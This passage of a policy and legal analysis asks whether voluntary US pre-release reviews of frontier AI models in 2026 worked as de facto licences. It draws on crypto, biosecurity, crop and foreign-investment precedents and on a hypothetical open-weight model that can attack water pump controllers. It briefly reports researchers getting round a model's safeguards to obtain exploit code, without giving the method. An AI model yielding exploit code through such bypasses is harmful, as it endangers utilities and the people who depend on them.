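However, Article 78 doesn't stop the Commission from using a submission to enforce the Act, which is why it collects the information. Authorities also remain free to exchange information and issue warnings. The Commission can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if it has an arrangement with them that guarantees adequate confidentiality. A separate directive makes exceptions to the protection for trade secrets, including for journalism and for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

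### Heron and the pump controller

Suppose that on 20 March, during the government's test, Heron's developer discovers that after two days of fine-tuning, Heron can write working attacks on a pump controller that many water utilities use. The developer reports the flaw in the controller, the fine-tuning method, the test scores and the planned release date. For the table, suppose also that the US information-sharing Act is in force and that a developer in the EU sends the same report to the Commission's AI Office.

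| Who wants to use the report? | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator | Not the flaw, against lawful activity; possibly the rest | Yes, to enforce the AI Act |
| A litigant | Often, by demanding the developer's own records | Often, if a court orders disclosure |
| A journalist | Probably not before release | Probably not before release |
| An intelligence agency | Yes, with limits on how it uses the flaw | No right of access under the AI Act |

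In the US, the flaw clearly counts as a cyber threat indicator, but it's less clear whether the fine-tuning method does. The 2015 Act covers ways of defeating a "security control", which it defines as a protection for an information system, and a model's training to refuse harmful requests may not count as one. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act doesn't specifically address AI and that some observers want Congress to expand its definitions. The Act probably doesn't protect the scores or the release date.

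The developer should therefore send two reports. One should describe the flaw and go through the Homeland Security process, with a copy to the controller's manufacturer so that repairs can begin. The other should contain everything about Heron and go to the testers under a confidentiality agreement that also restricts the report's use in enforcement. Without that restriction, a US regulator could use it. Even the flaw report wouldn't protect a company that advertised Heron as harmless after learning otherwise, because the Act shields only lawful activities.

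A lawsuit could also force a developer to disclose its records. Suppose an attacker uses the published weights in June to damage a utility's pumps, and the utility sues Heron's developer for negligence. The 2015 Act protects the developer from lawsuits over sharing the flaw, but not from lawsuits over the decision to publish Heron. The utility can ask the court to order the developer to hand over its test records, and public-records exemptions wouldn't help, because they apply only to government agencies. Ropes & Gray mentions a similar risk, that someone could later subpoena vulnerability data shared with the clearinghouse. A judge can keep the records from the public while letting the utility's lawyers read them.

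The report could hurt the developer by proving that it knew of the danger seven weeks before release, but it could also help by showing that the developer looked for the danger and warned people in time. A company that never tests for dangerous abilities has no such record, but it may look more negligent.

In the EU, Article 78's confidentiality duty binds the authorities, but a court could still order the developer to disclose its own files. The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose relevant evidence while protecting trade secrets. Only individuals can bring claims under it, so an injured resident could use it but the utility couldn't. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that profits from Heron might struggle to claim that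 exemption.

The journalist would probably fail at first. A US agency could withhold the flaw under the 2015 Act and much of the rest under Exemption 4, although it would have to release any parts it could reasonably separate from the exempt material. Delay may matter as much as the exemptions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that a simple request to the Department of Education took an average of 171 days in the 2025 fiscal year. At that pace, a request filed on 20 March would get an answer on 7 September, four months after Heron's release. EU institutions normally have 15 working days to answer a request and can extend the deadline once. They can withhold information to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure.

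The intelligence agency can get the information most easily in the US. The Homeland Security process has to pass indicators on to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The 2015 Act lets agencies use indicators only for listed purposes, chiefly protecting systems, responding to specific serious threats and prosecuting certain crimes. Breaking into a foreign water system doesn't obviously fit any of these. But the limits apply only to what the developer shared. If NSA testers find the same flaw by running Heron themselves, the Act doesn't restrict them, and the government can decide through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process whether to keep the flaw for its own use.

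The AI Act gives European intelligence services no right to see the report. A national authority could still receive a warning based on it, and the Act doesn't regulate what member states do for national security.

### Secrecy and public scrutiny

Developers have good reasons to demand confidentiality. In a voluntary system they can refuse to take part, and publishing the pump flaw too early would put water users at risk. But in the US, secrecy now extends well beyond what developers submit. According to Bot Mutiny, the government cited the 2015 Act as one of its grounds for withholding its review framework in October. General rules for reviewing models seem unlikely to count as threat indicators or defensive measures, although parts of the document might.

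Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get access, without oversight from Congress or the public. In a declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026), an investor with more than 25 years in the industry said they had never before had to make decisions in a sector whose federal framework outsiders couldn't read. These statements come from one side of a lawsuit, but the complaint about unreadable rules doesn't depend on whether officials have abused them.

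CAISI may also be publishing less about its test results. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reports that officials ordered a halt in June, after CAISI had published more than 40 evaluations. The Standing is a little-known site, and any halt was incomplete, because CAISI and AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 in July. That assessment also shows that testers can publish useful findings about a model's hacking abilities before its weights are released, without giving attackers a list of unfixed flaws.

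The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to take institutions' word alone that AI is safe. Providing verifiable evidence doesn't require publishing everything. The EU, for example, publishes the rules and powers that govern its review of models but keeps companies' submissions confidential. The 2015 Act also provides for inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to review every two years how agencies have used shared information and to publish the unclassified parts of their findings.

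There is therefore little reason to keep a review's rules secret. Publishing its criteria, deadlines, permitted uses of information and responsible officials would reveal no developer's trade secrets, and officials could still keep the detailed hacking benchmarks classified. The reasons for protecting developers' submissions are much stronger, but for open weights most of them are temporary. Officials could publish a summary of Heron's test results on 7 May, when anyone can begin checking them, and add the pump flaw once utilities have had time to install the repair.

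## How can a review without a veto come to work as a licence?

A review without a veto works as a licence when a developer that disagrees with the government still can't risk publishing. This can happen without officials intending it, because the same government regulates the company, buys its products or rewards companies that cooperate. Among older US reviews, NSA review of cryptography papers stayed largely advisory for a decade, but companies found it hard to skip federal reviews of genetically engineered crops and sensitive foreign investments.

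### Three tests

A formally optional review is a de facto licence if it meets three tests:

- an objection from the government, or its silence, delays the release;
- declining to take part carries a penalty, such as a lost contract;
- the developer has no practical appeal, because nobody independent can overrule the reviewers in time.

All three conditions have to hold. If declining has no consequences, a developer can avoid the delay by not taking part. If a developer can appeal quickly, the reviewers don't make the final decision. Only a quick appeal would help, because Heron's developer planned to publish just 60 days after notifying the government, and a court ruling a year later would come too late.

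A review without a veto works as a licence if a company reads the findings, still thinks the release is safe and waits anyway. If government testers show the company that Heron can attack water pumps and it postpones the release out of alarm, they have persuaded it. A high participation rate is therefore weak evidence of a licence, since companies may join because they find the testing useful. What happens to companies that refuse is better evidence.

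### The case for threats

*Agency Threats* (Wu, 2011) defends using threats instead of rules when an industry is changing fast. Wu counts warning letters, speeches and private meetings as threats if an agency uses them to signal that it may act against particular behaviour. An agency that writes a rule for a new industry knows too little about it, and may put a mistake into law that lasts for years. If it does nothing, it gives up public oversight while the industry takes shape. A threat lets it influence companies at once and adjust later. Wu thinks threats are much harder to justify in settled industries.

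Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, replies that an agency can also investigate before it acts, and can issue emergency rules when it has to move quickly. He uses one of Wu's own examples against him. In 2004 the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", which the commission had never made into rules. It then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls. The company paid $15,000 to end the investigation and admitted no wrongdoing. According to Brito, courts later found repeatedly that the commission had no authority to make such rules. But a small company had little reason to spend far more than $15,000 to prove that in court.

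Advanced AI fits Wu's description of an uncertain industry. Open weights strengthen his argument in one respect, because an agency that waits for a formal rule can't apply it to copies people have already downloaded. But Wu relies on agencies revising their demands as they learn more, and outsiders can check whether they do only if they know what the demands were. Álvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Ruling by bullying*, points out that officials often make regulatory threats in private.

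### Why companies follow advice

Officials may not need to threaten anyone. For *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, Parrillo interviewed 135 people from agencies, industry, advocacy groups and unions about guidance, the documents in which US agencies explain how they plan to use their powers. Guidance is supposed to be nonbinding, but companies often felt overwhelming pressure to follow it. Parrillo identifies four main reasons:

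- The company needs the agency's approval for something, such as a permit.
- The agency monitors the company constantly, and the company wants its goodwill for the day it finds a violation.
- The company employs compliance officers, whose training and careers give them reasons to stay on good terms with the agency.
- An enforcement case would be expensive, even if the company won.

Companies were less likely to follow guidance where most of these conditions were weak or absent. Parrillo's examples include federal consumer protection and workplace safety rules for all but large firms. He concludes that the pressure to follow guidance comes mostly from the laws agencies administer, and seldom from any plan to coerce.

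He found his interviewees through referrals, so the study is better evidence of how the pressure works than of how common it is. The study may also miss other motives for following guidance. Chen notes in *A “Worm’s Eye” View of the Practical Effect of Guidance* that schools followed federal guidance on language and sexual harassment even though the agency that issued it rarely went to court.

An agency could relieve the pressure by granting exceptions, but Parrillo found that agencies hesitate for good reasons. A favour to one company puts its competitors at a disadvantage, and they will complain or ask for the same treatment. If officials let one AI developer finish its review in ten days, its rivals will want ten days too. Officials may find it easier to hold everyone to 30 days, in which case the maximum in the rules becomes the norm.

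If Heron's developer is a start-up that only publishes weights, it may need no permits and have no compliance department. If it is a large cloud company, it probably deals with several agencies every week.

### Five sources of pressure

A government can use a power it holds for another purpose, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it applied export controls to two of Anthropic's hosted models. Officials used patent law in a similar way against the computer scientist George Davida, who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that the Patent Office ordered him to keep the invention secret or risk a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reason and mentioned no appeal. The government withdrew the order after public protest. Davida was exposed to this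 pressure because he had asked for a patent, and an AI company that needs approval for a merger or an export is exposed in the same way.

Losing a government customer can cost a developer more than waiting. Suppose Heron's developer earns $40 million a year from government contracts, and a further 30-day delay would cost it $3 million. If publishing on time carries more than a 7.5% chance of losing a year's contract income, waiting is cheaper. An official's vague disappointment might create that much doubt. Research grants can have the same effect, or their terms can require a review. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists review clauses in grants and contracts among the causes of conflict between cryptographers and the government.

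When the threshold for review is secret, as with the classified benchmarks under Executive Order 14409, a developer has to approach the government to learn whether its model qualifies, as Reddy observes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. By then officials know about the model, and a developer that walks away after hearing that it qualifies looks worse than one that never asked. Secrecy also removes the clarity that companies value most in official advice. They want to know what they may and may not do so that they can build a business around it, according to *Uncovering the Hidden World of Administrative Guidance*, Rubin's (2022) review of Parrillo's study.

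If officials help choose which organisations get a model first, taking part in the review becomes a commercial asset, as Reddy notes. A participating developer can offer important customers a place on the list. Ropes & Gray expect that the US order could create tiers, with some companies regularly getting the most capable models before others. With open weights, the head start ends on publication day, but a customer that also wants early access to the next model has a reason to prefer a developer on good terms with officials.

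*Liability.* A written objection from the government would be powerful evidence against a developer if someone later used the model to cause harm. Even without an objection, skipping the review could look careless, because Ropes & Gray warn that voluntary frameworks with wide participation tend to become standards of care. The risk may be greater for open-weight developers. A hosted provider can show a court that it monitored users and cut off the attacker, while an open-weight developer has to defend publishing the model after the government advised against it.

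Reddy also considers the opposite outcome, in which nothing forces developers to come forward and the framework becomes irrelevant. He thinks this is unlikely given how the US government has treated AI companies, but it is the natural result where all five sources of pressure are weak.

### Cryptography papers

The closest precedent for reviewing open-weight models is the NSA's review of cryptography papers, because it also covered information that nobody could withdraw after publication. It began in July 1977, when an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned the engineering society IEEE that papers at a coming conference might break arms export law. The agency said he had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer told Martin Hellman, one of the researchers, that the university would defend him but couldn't go to jail for him, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014). Hellman presented the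 work anyway. He also spoke in place of two of his students, because a prosecution would have been harder on them than on a tenured professor.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried to get a law restricting such research, but his bill was "dead on arrival", according to the agency's internal history. The Justice Department had also concluded in a 1978 memo that using the export rules to stop researchers from publishing their own cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional. Inman called for a dialogue with academics and warned that the agency might return to Congress if the dialogue failed. In 1981 a group of researchers, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel proposed a voluntary system.

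Authors would send papers to the NSA and to a journal at the same time. The agency would return them promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody would have to take part or accept the advice. Davida, the only dissenter from the proposal, feared that a voluntary system would be a first step towards a compulsory one.

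Accounts conflict on how widely researchers participated. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) quotes a 1982 book that described the system as "all but officially ignored". Wallerstein, however, counted about 46 submissions by 1982, in a field that published fewer than 100 papers a year. Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* puts the total at more than 500 by January 1988, or roughly 80 a year after the first count. The field was growing, so the share of papers submitted is unknown, but researchers clearly weren't ignoring the system by then.

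The NSA raised security concerns about only two of the first 46 papers, and both cases ended in agreement. It later told Landau that it had asked for changes in "a small number" of the 500 papers. At least one researcher left work unpublished at its request. Landau also reports that some computer scientists thought even voluntary submission had a chilling effect, which these figures can't measure.

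The system stayed advisory mainly because the journal considered the paper without waiting for the NSA's reply. The NSA disliked this arrangement because a single "blockbuster" paper could be published before the agency had finished reading it. The legal threat behind the system was also weak, since Congress had shown no interest in a new law and the Justice Department doubted the old one.

In August 1982, Pierce reports, three federal departments used a threat under the same export rules to force the removal of more than 100 unclassified papers from an optical engineering conference in San Diego. So the legal doubts alone don't explain why cryptographers kept their freedom. They had also organised, attracted sympathetic press coverage and negotiated terms in advance.

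The government had more influence over researchers' grants. When the National Science Foundation funded the cryptographer Leonard Adleman in 1980, it required him to hold back any results that might need classification while officials reviewed them, for up to 60 days. MIT objected to the same wording in a grant for his colleague Ronald Rivest and negotiated a change. Inman recalled that the review of papers lasted a decade and then "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied.

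### Encryption code and the email notice

The US has also regulated the publication of encryption source code. Publishing code is more like publishing weights than publishing a paper, because people can run it. By 2009, anyone could post encryption source code online without review if they sent the government its web address or a copy by the time they posted it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls.

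Unlike the NSA's review of papers, this notice was compulsory. Without it, code often stayed under the export rules and their licensing requirements, as the law firm Kelley Drye explains in *BIS eliminates most reporting requirements for open source and mass market encryption*. But a developer could publish immediately after emailing the notice, without waiting for an answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that the code leaves export control once the developer has sent the notice.

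There is no good estimate of how many developers complied. In 2021 the government dropped the notice requirement for most published encryption code (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Export Administration Regulations*, 2021). It still requires notice for "non-standard cryptography", which mainly means methods that no recognised standards body has approved. A developer who doesn't send that notice has to find another exception or get a licence, according to the Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography*.

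The email notice shows that a compulsory rule can leave the decision to publish entirely with the developer. It also gave the government very little, because any dangerous code an official found through the email would already have been online.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the US, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. On 20 December the US government announced the advice of its biosecurity board, a panel of outside experts who could not forbid publication. The board recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

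Both teams and both journals cooperated, at least at first. The editors held the papers, but *Science* said its response would depend on a plan for getting the missing details to scientists who needed them, and nobody produced a workable system for doing that. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised papers and new information, then unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published on 2 May, 134 days after the announcement, and *Science* on 22 June, after 185 days.

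So advice without legal force delayed publication for months. It is unknown what would have happened if a journal had refused. The US government had funded both projects, which gave researchers who hoped for more grants a reason to cooperate, though many also took the danger seriously. Public argument and a second review led the board to reverse its position, which suggests that this was not a full licence.

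Fouchier did face a real licensing requirement, from a different government. Dutch officials insisted that he needed an export licence to send his revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and got it in April 2012. An open-weight developer could likewise pass an advisory review in one country and face a binding rule in another.

### Genetically engineered crops

Since the 1990s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has invited developers of genetically engineered crops to consult it before selling food from them. A developer discusses the crop with the agency and submits a summary of its safety data. If the agency is satisfied, it sends a letter saying that it has no further questions. The letter is not an approval, and the developer remains responsible for the food's safety.

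Nearly all developers have taken part in the FDA's voluntary consultations. In 2001 the agency proposed making notice compulsory at least 120 days before sale, but it never finalised the proposal. It said at the time that, as far as it knew, developers had consulted it on every genetically engineered food then on the US market. The FDA has since completed consultations on well over 100 crop varieties, and developers normally wait for its letter before they sell.

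Developers have reason to wait for the FDA's letter because the agency can act against food after it reaches the market. If it decides a crop contains an unapproved additive, it can ask a court to let it seize the food. Developers also want the letter because food companies and foreign buyers may refuse a crop without it. And developers deal with the FDA repeatedly, which fits Parrillo's explanation.

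The consultation therefore comes close to a de facto licence. If the agency keeps asking questions, the product's release is delayed. A company can sell the crop anyway and defend itself in court, but by then it may have lost its buyers. The evidence doesn't include a company that wanted to refuse to take part and couldn't. Since nearly everyone took part, it is hard to tell how much of the cooperation came from pressure and how much from the commercial value of the letter.

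### Foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, an interagency body led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of US companies for security risks. For most of the committee's history, filing was voluntary. Since 2018 the law has required a filing for some deals, chiefly those involving sensitive technology or foreign governments, but filing is still voluntary for many others.

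Unlike the other four reviews, this one is backed by a veto. The president can block a deal or order the buyer to sell, and if the parties never filed, this power has no time limit. A deal the committee has cleared is normally safe from later action. A full review can take 45 days and the investigation that follows another 45, after which the president has 15 days to decide.

The committee received 342 filings in 2023, but nobody knows how many eligible deals went unreported. Investors in harmless businesses often see no need to file, but skipping it is a serious risk when the business is sensitive. The Chinese company Kunlun bought a majority of the dating app Grindr in 2016 without filing. Three years later the committee pressed Kunlun to sell because of the personal data the app held, and Kunlun sold in 2020.

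Appeals are limited. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon. Two years later, a federal appeals court held that Ralls should have been able to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but by law courts cannot review the president's decision itself. For sensitive deals, voluntary filing thus meets all three tests. The government rarely has to issue a formal order, because companies that expect one usually withdraw or accept conditions.

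### What separates advice from a licence

| Review | Objection or silence causes delay? | Penalty for declining | Practical appeal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography papers | Rarely | Uncertain; officials hinted at new laws | Committee of five | Advisory |
| Encryption source code | No | Code could stay under export licensing | Not needed | Compulsory notice, no licence |
| Bird flu papers | Yes, for months | Unknown; nobody refused | Second review | Advisory, but able to delay |
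| Engineered crops | Yes | Lost buyers and possible enforcement | Only by selling first and going to court | Practically compulsory |
| Sensitive foreign investments | Yes | The government may undo the deal | Courts can correct procedure only | De facto licence with a legal veto behind it |

The two reviews that companies found hardest to skip are the only ones where the government can still act years later, by reversing a deal or removing food from shops. A company that goes ahead without clearance therefore remains at risk, and its customers and lenders know it. Clearance is valuable because it ends that uncertainty. The government cannot reverse the publication of a paper or program.

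Open weights resemble the papers in this respect. If Heron's developer publishes on 9 April despite an objection, officials can only punish the company, for instance by ending its contracts or restricting its next model. To prevent the release, they have to apply pressure beforehand, which gives them a reason to press hardest in the final days of a review, when the company has least time to appeal.

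The effect of that pressure depends more on the company than on the model. Most cryptographers needed little from the government except grants, and they had a journal ready to print their work whether or not the NSA had replied. A start-up with private funding and no federal customers would be in a similar position. A cloud company that sells to the military and plans another model next year is more like a crop developer that will need the FDA again, so the cloud company would probably hold Heron back.

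## Did US reviews in 2026 work as a licence?

For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, US government review probably worked as a licence for the most capable hosted models. Export controls took two Anthropic models off the market in June, and two weeks later OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. There is much less evidence on later releases, and none of these cases involved published weights.

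### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary.

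Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The letter required a licence to provide either model to any foreign person. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone within hours.

The two sides disagree about what led to the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's case as described by David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable, and Anthropic refused. He compared what the bypass made possible to a working cyber weapon, and presented the export controls as a last resort.

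Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company considered the flaws minor and already known. It later reported that every other model it tried could reproduce the exploit code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

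If those tests are right, attackers already had substitutes for everything in Amazon's report, so the shutdown gave little protection against it. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they cover only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable. Officials may have worried that a better bypass could get more out of a model that Anthropic considers the best in the world at hacking.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter in which the department told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required". By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable became available again on 1 July.

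Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. DW reports that the restrictions ended after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Some of these commitments continued existing work, but Anthropic got the restrictions lifted partly by agreeing to take part in the kind of testing that the executive order calls voluntary.

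### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices, one responsible for cyber policy and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to restrict its next model to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

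On 26 June, OpenAI announced a limited preview at the government's request and said it had told officials who the partners were (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). It objected to making this kind of process the "long-term default", arguing that it kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI still described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

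CAISI evaluated GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light". OpenAI released the model to the public the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

A White House official disputed the report. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. But OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders, according to *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026). The withheld White House messages clearing trusted partners begin on 25 June, the day before the preview. For early access, these messages are hard to reconcile with the official's denial, but they don't show that anyone approved the public launch.

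OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that the company had made "many changes" during the talks, but did not say what they were. He approved of government testing as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next review to go more smoothly.

### Releases since July

The next major test was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level on the company's own scale of hacking ability. SiliconANGLE reports that these abilities delayed the release by several weeks.

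The delay could be due to an official request, OpenAI's own caution or both. The last trusted-partner message came two weeks after Astra's release, but public summaries of the messages don't name the models.

Astra's release also shows that the government did not keep the most capable hacking models from the public indefinitely. If the reviews were a licensing system, officials approved models more dangerous than the ones they had stopped in June.

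### What the shutdown cost defenders

Mythos 5 partners were using the model for defensive work when they lost access to it. Kelley (2026), in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*, reports that more than 30 industry and academic professionals signed a letter in mid-June opposing the restrictions, citing international competition and the need to patch vulnerable networks.

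According to thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, more than 100 American institutions regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, after 14 days without it. Partners abroad waited longer.

The signatories' concern is reasonable, but probably few repairs were lost. Partners had only had Mythos 5 for three days, and some could still use the older Mythos Preview. At the illustrative repair rate from earlier, about 9% of defenders would finish their work in any 14-day period, and those with the older model would have lost only part of that progress.

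Some of the disruption continued after Fable returned. Anthropic says its new filter blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which is the work many defenders do. The filter may be worth this daily disruption to users.

### Conner's argument for a de facto licence

Adam Conner makes the fullest case that these events created a licensing system, in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. His argument can be set out as four premises:

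1. Officials decide in practice what standards a leading model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it.
2. They have shown that they will punish a company that resists, by using export controls against Anthropic ten days after an order that disclaimed licensing.
3. Other developers have taken note and comply, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.
4. Congress has not authorised this power, and secrecy keeps outsiders from checking how officials use it.

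Conner concludes that no single step created a licensing regime, but that the steps together amount to one. He worries that officials could abuse it, for example by secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee.

The administration's own defence supports the premise that refusal was punished. If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused a request and the export controls followed, refusing carried a severe penalty. Anthropic says officials overreacted to weak evidence. That account makes the government look more arbitrary, but it also makes the link between refusal and punishment less clear.

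Conner has less evidence that fear motivated OpenAI. He is certain that the company noticed what had happened to Anthropic, which is hard to doubt, but that doesn't prove OpenAI would have refused without the threat. The lack of authority and the secrecy explain why a licence would be dangerous, but they don't help show that one exists, since a review can be secret and still optional.

### The three tests applied

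The table applies the three tests for a de facto licence to each case.

| Test | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection or silence causes delay? | Officials forced a withdrawal after release | Yes, 13 days | Several weeks' delay, but the government's part is unclear |
| Penalty for declining? | Yes, by Sacks's account | None announced, but Anthropic's models were offline | Unknown |
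| Practical appeal? | Negotiation; a customer's lawsuit came too late | Negotiation only, as far as is known | Unknown |

For 18 days, Anthropic needed a legal licence, rather than a de facto one, to give foreigners access. This requirement was unrelated to the executive order's voluntary review.

GPT-5.6 is the better example of an optional review that worked as a licence. OpenAI had planned an open launch on 26 June and could lawfully have gone ahead. It waited while a government order kept its main rival's models offline, and no independent body could have ruled on the request within two weeks. Quartz (2026) notes that the arrangement also went further than the executive order, because officials were reviewing the customer list as well as the model.

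### How strong the replies are

The White House relies on the order's statement that it does not create mandatory licensing, but that statement is not evidence of how companies behave when the same officials hold other powers.

Defenders of the administration can also argue that the June controls were separate from the review. The controls rest on older law, and the Commerce Department applied them to models already on the market. The government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and the launch went ahead, so the review blocked nothing in Anthropic's case. But other companies have now seen that a model can launch after government testing and still be shut down three days later, which gives them a reason to seek explicit clearance.

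OpenAI's consent is harder to interpret. In its announcement, the company said that GPT-5.6 didn't cross its most serious threshold for hacking, and called the limited preview the strongest path to a broad release. This suggests OpenAI thought its model was safe but waited anyway. However, it also cited uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for a phased release, and Altman's "many changes" suggest that government testers found things worth fixing. Officials probably persuaded OpenAI on some points and pressured it on the timing.

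Two episodes may also be too few to make a system. Both happened before officials finished their framework, and Anthropic was already in a separate fight with the Pentagon. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies without clear rules, which fits the evidence better than "system" does. Developers may not find this very reassuring, since a company that can't tell what triggers an intervention has to be cautious about everything.

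At the end of June, Dean Ball, a policy writer whose views thezvi summarises, expected the White House to refuse releases by default until it had rules. GPT-5.6 came out in early July, almost a month before the framework was complete, so the default was weaker than he feared.

The government's strongest argument is that it may sometimes need to stop a model quickly. Conner accepts this and concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block dangerous models only days before the letter arrived. Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review that could lead to a temporary order, with written findings within 30 days. In July, House members introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model after a catastrophic incident, according to TechRepublic's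 *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

These are good arguments for giving the government an emergency power, but they don't show that the 2026 reviews were optional. Most people who make these arguments want Congress to write the power into law because officials have been improvising one.

### If the models had had open weights

Anthropic could obey the June letter within hours and bring Fable back with a better filter. The developer of an open-weight model can't do either, so officials who wanted the same result with Heron would have had to act before 7 May.

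Open-weight models also couldn't meet the standard that officials applied to Fable. Anthropic warned that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, the industry could hardly release anything. An open-weight developer can't promise to fix a bypass, so officials would have to judge the model without its safeguards.

A staggered release like OpenAI's could work for Heron only if Heron's developer offered hosted access before releasing the weights. A request to limit early users would then delay the release of the weights as well.

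### Whether export law reaches a model

Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations. These rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export. They also let the department impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without the usual public rulemaking. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model.

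He finds the legal theory plausible for weights and doubtful for hosted access. When a customer abroad uses a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and export rules have not traditionally covered remote use of American software. In January the House passed a bill to extend the rules to remote use, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. The department could argue that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for building cyberattack tools, are controlled technology. It would then have to explain why it banned all foreign access instead of only those answers.

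Open weights remove this difficulty, because a foreigner who downloads Heron receives the weights themselves. But export rules generally don't apply to published software and information, and the Biden administration's short-lived controls on model weights didn't cover published ones. Heron's developer could therefore argue that it doesn't need a licence to publish. The Commerce Department could answer that a letter sent before publication already bound the company. A court would probably have to decide, and Heron's developer might not want to be the test case.

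### When informal pressure is unlawful

The First Amendment also limits informal threats by officials. The Supreme Court's leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. Its notices thanked them in advance for their cooperation and mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Court held that the commission was running an unlawful system of censorship, even though the distributor was formally free to ignore the notices.

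*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to a financial regulator. According to the National Rifle Association, New York's superintendent of financial services told the insurer Lloyd's that she would go easy on unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously allowed the association's claim to proceed. Officials may criticise and try to persuade, but they may not punish or suppress speech through conduct that people would reasonably understand as a threat of official action. Courts consider the official's words and tone, power over the target, any mention of consequences, and how the target understood the message. An appeals court later held the superintendent immune from damages, so a company can be right about the law and still recover no damages.

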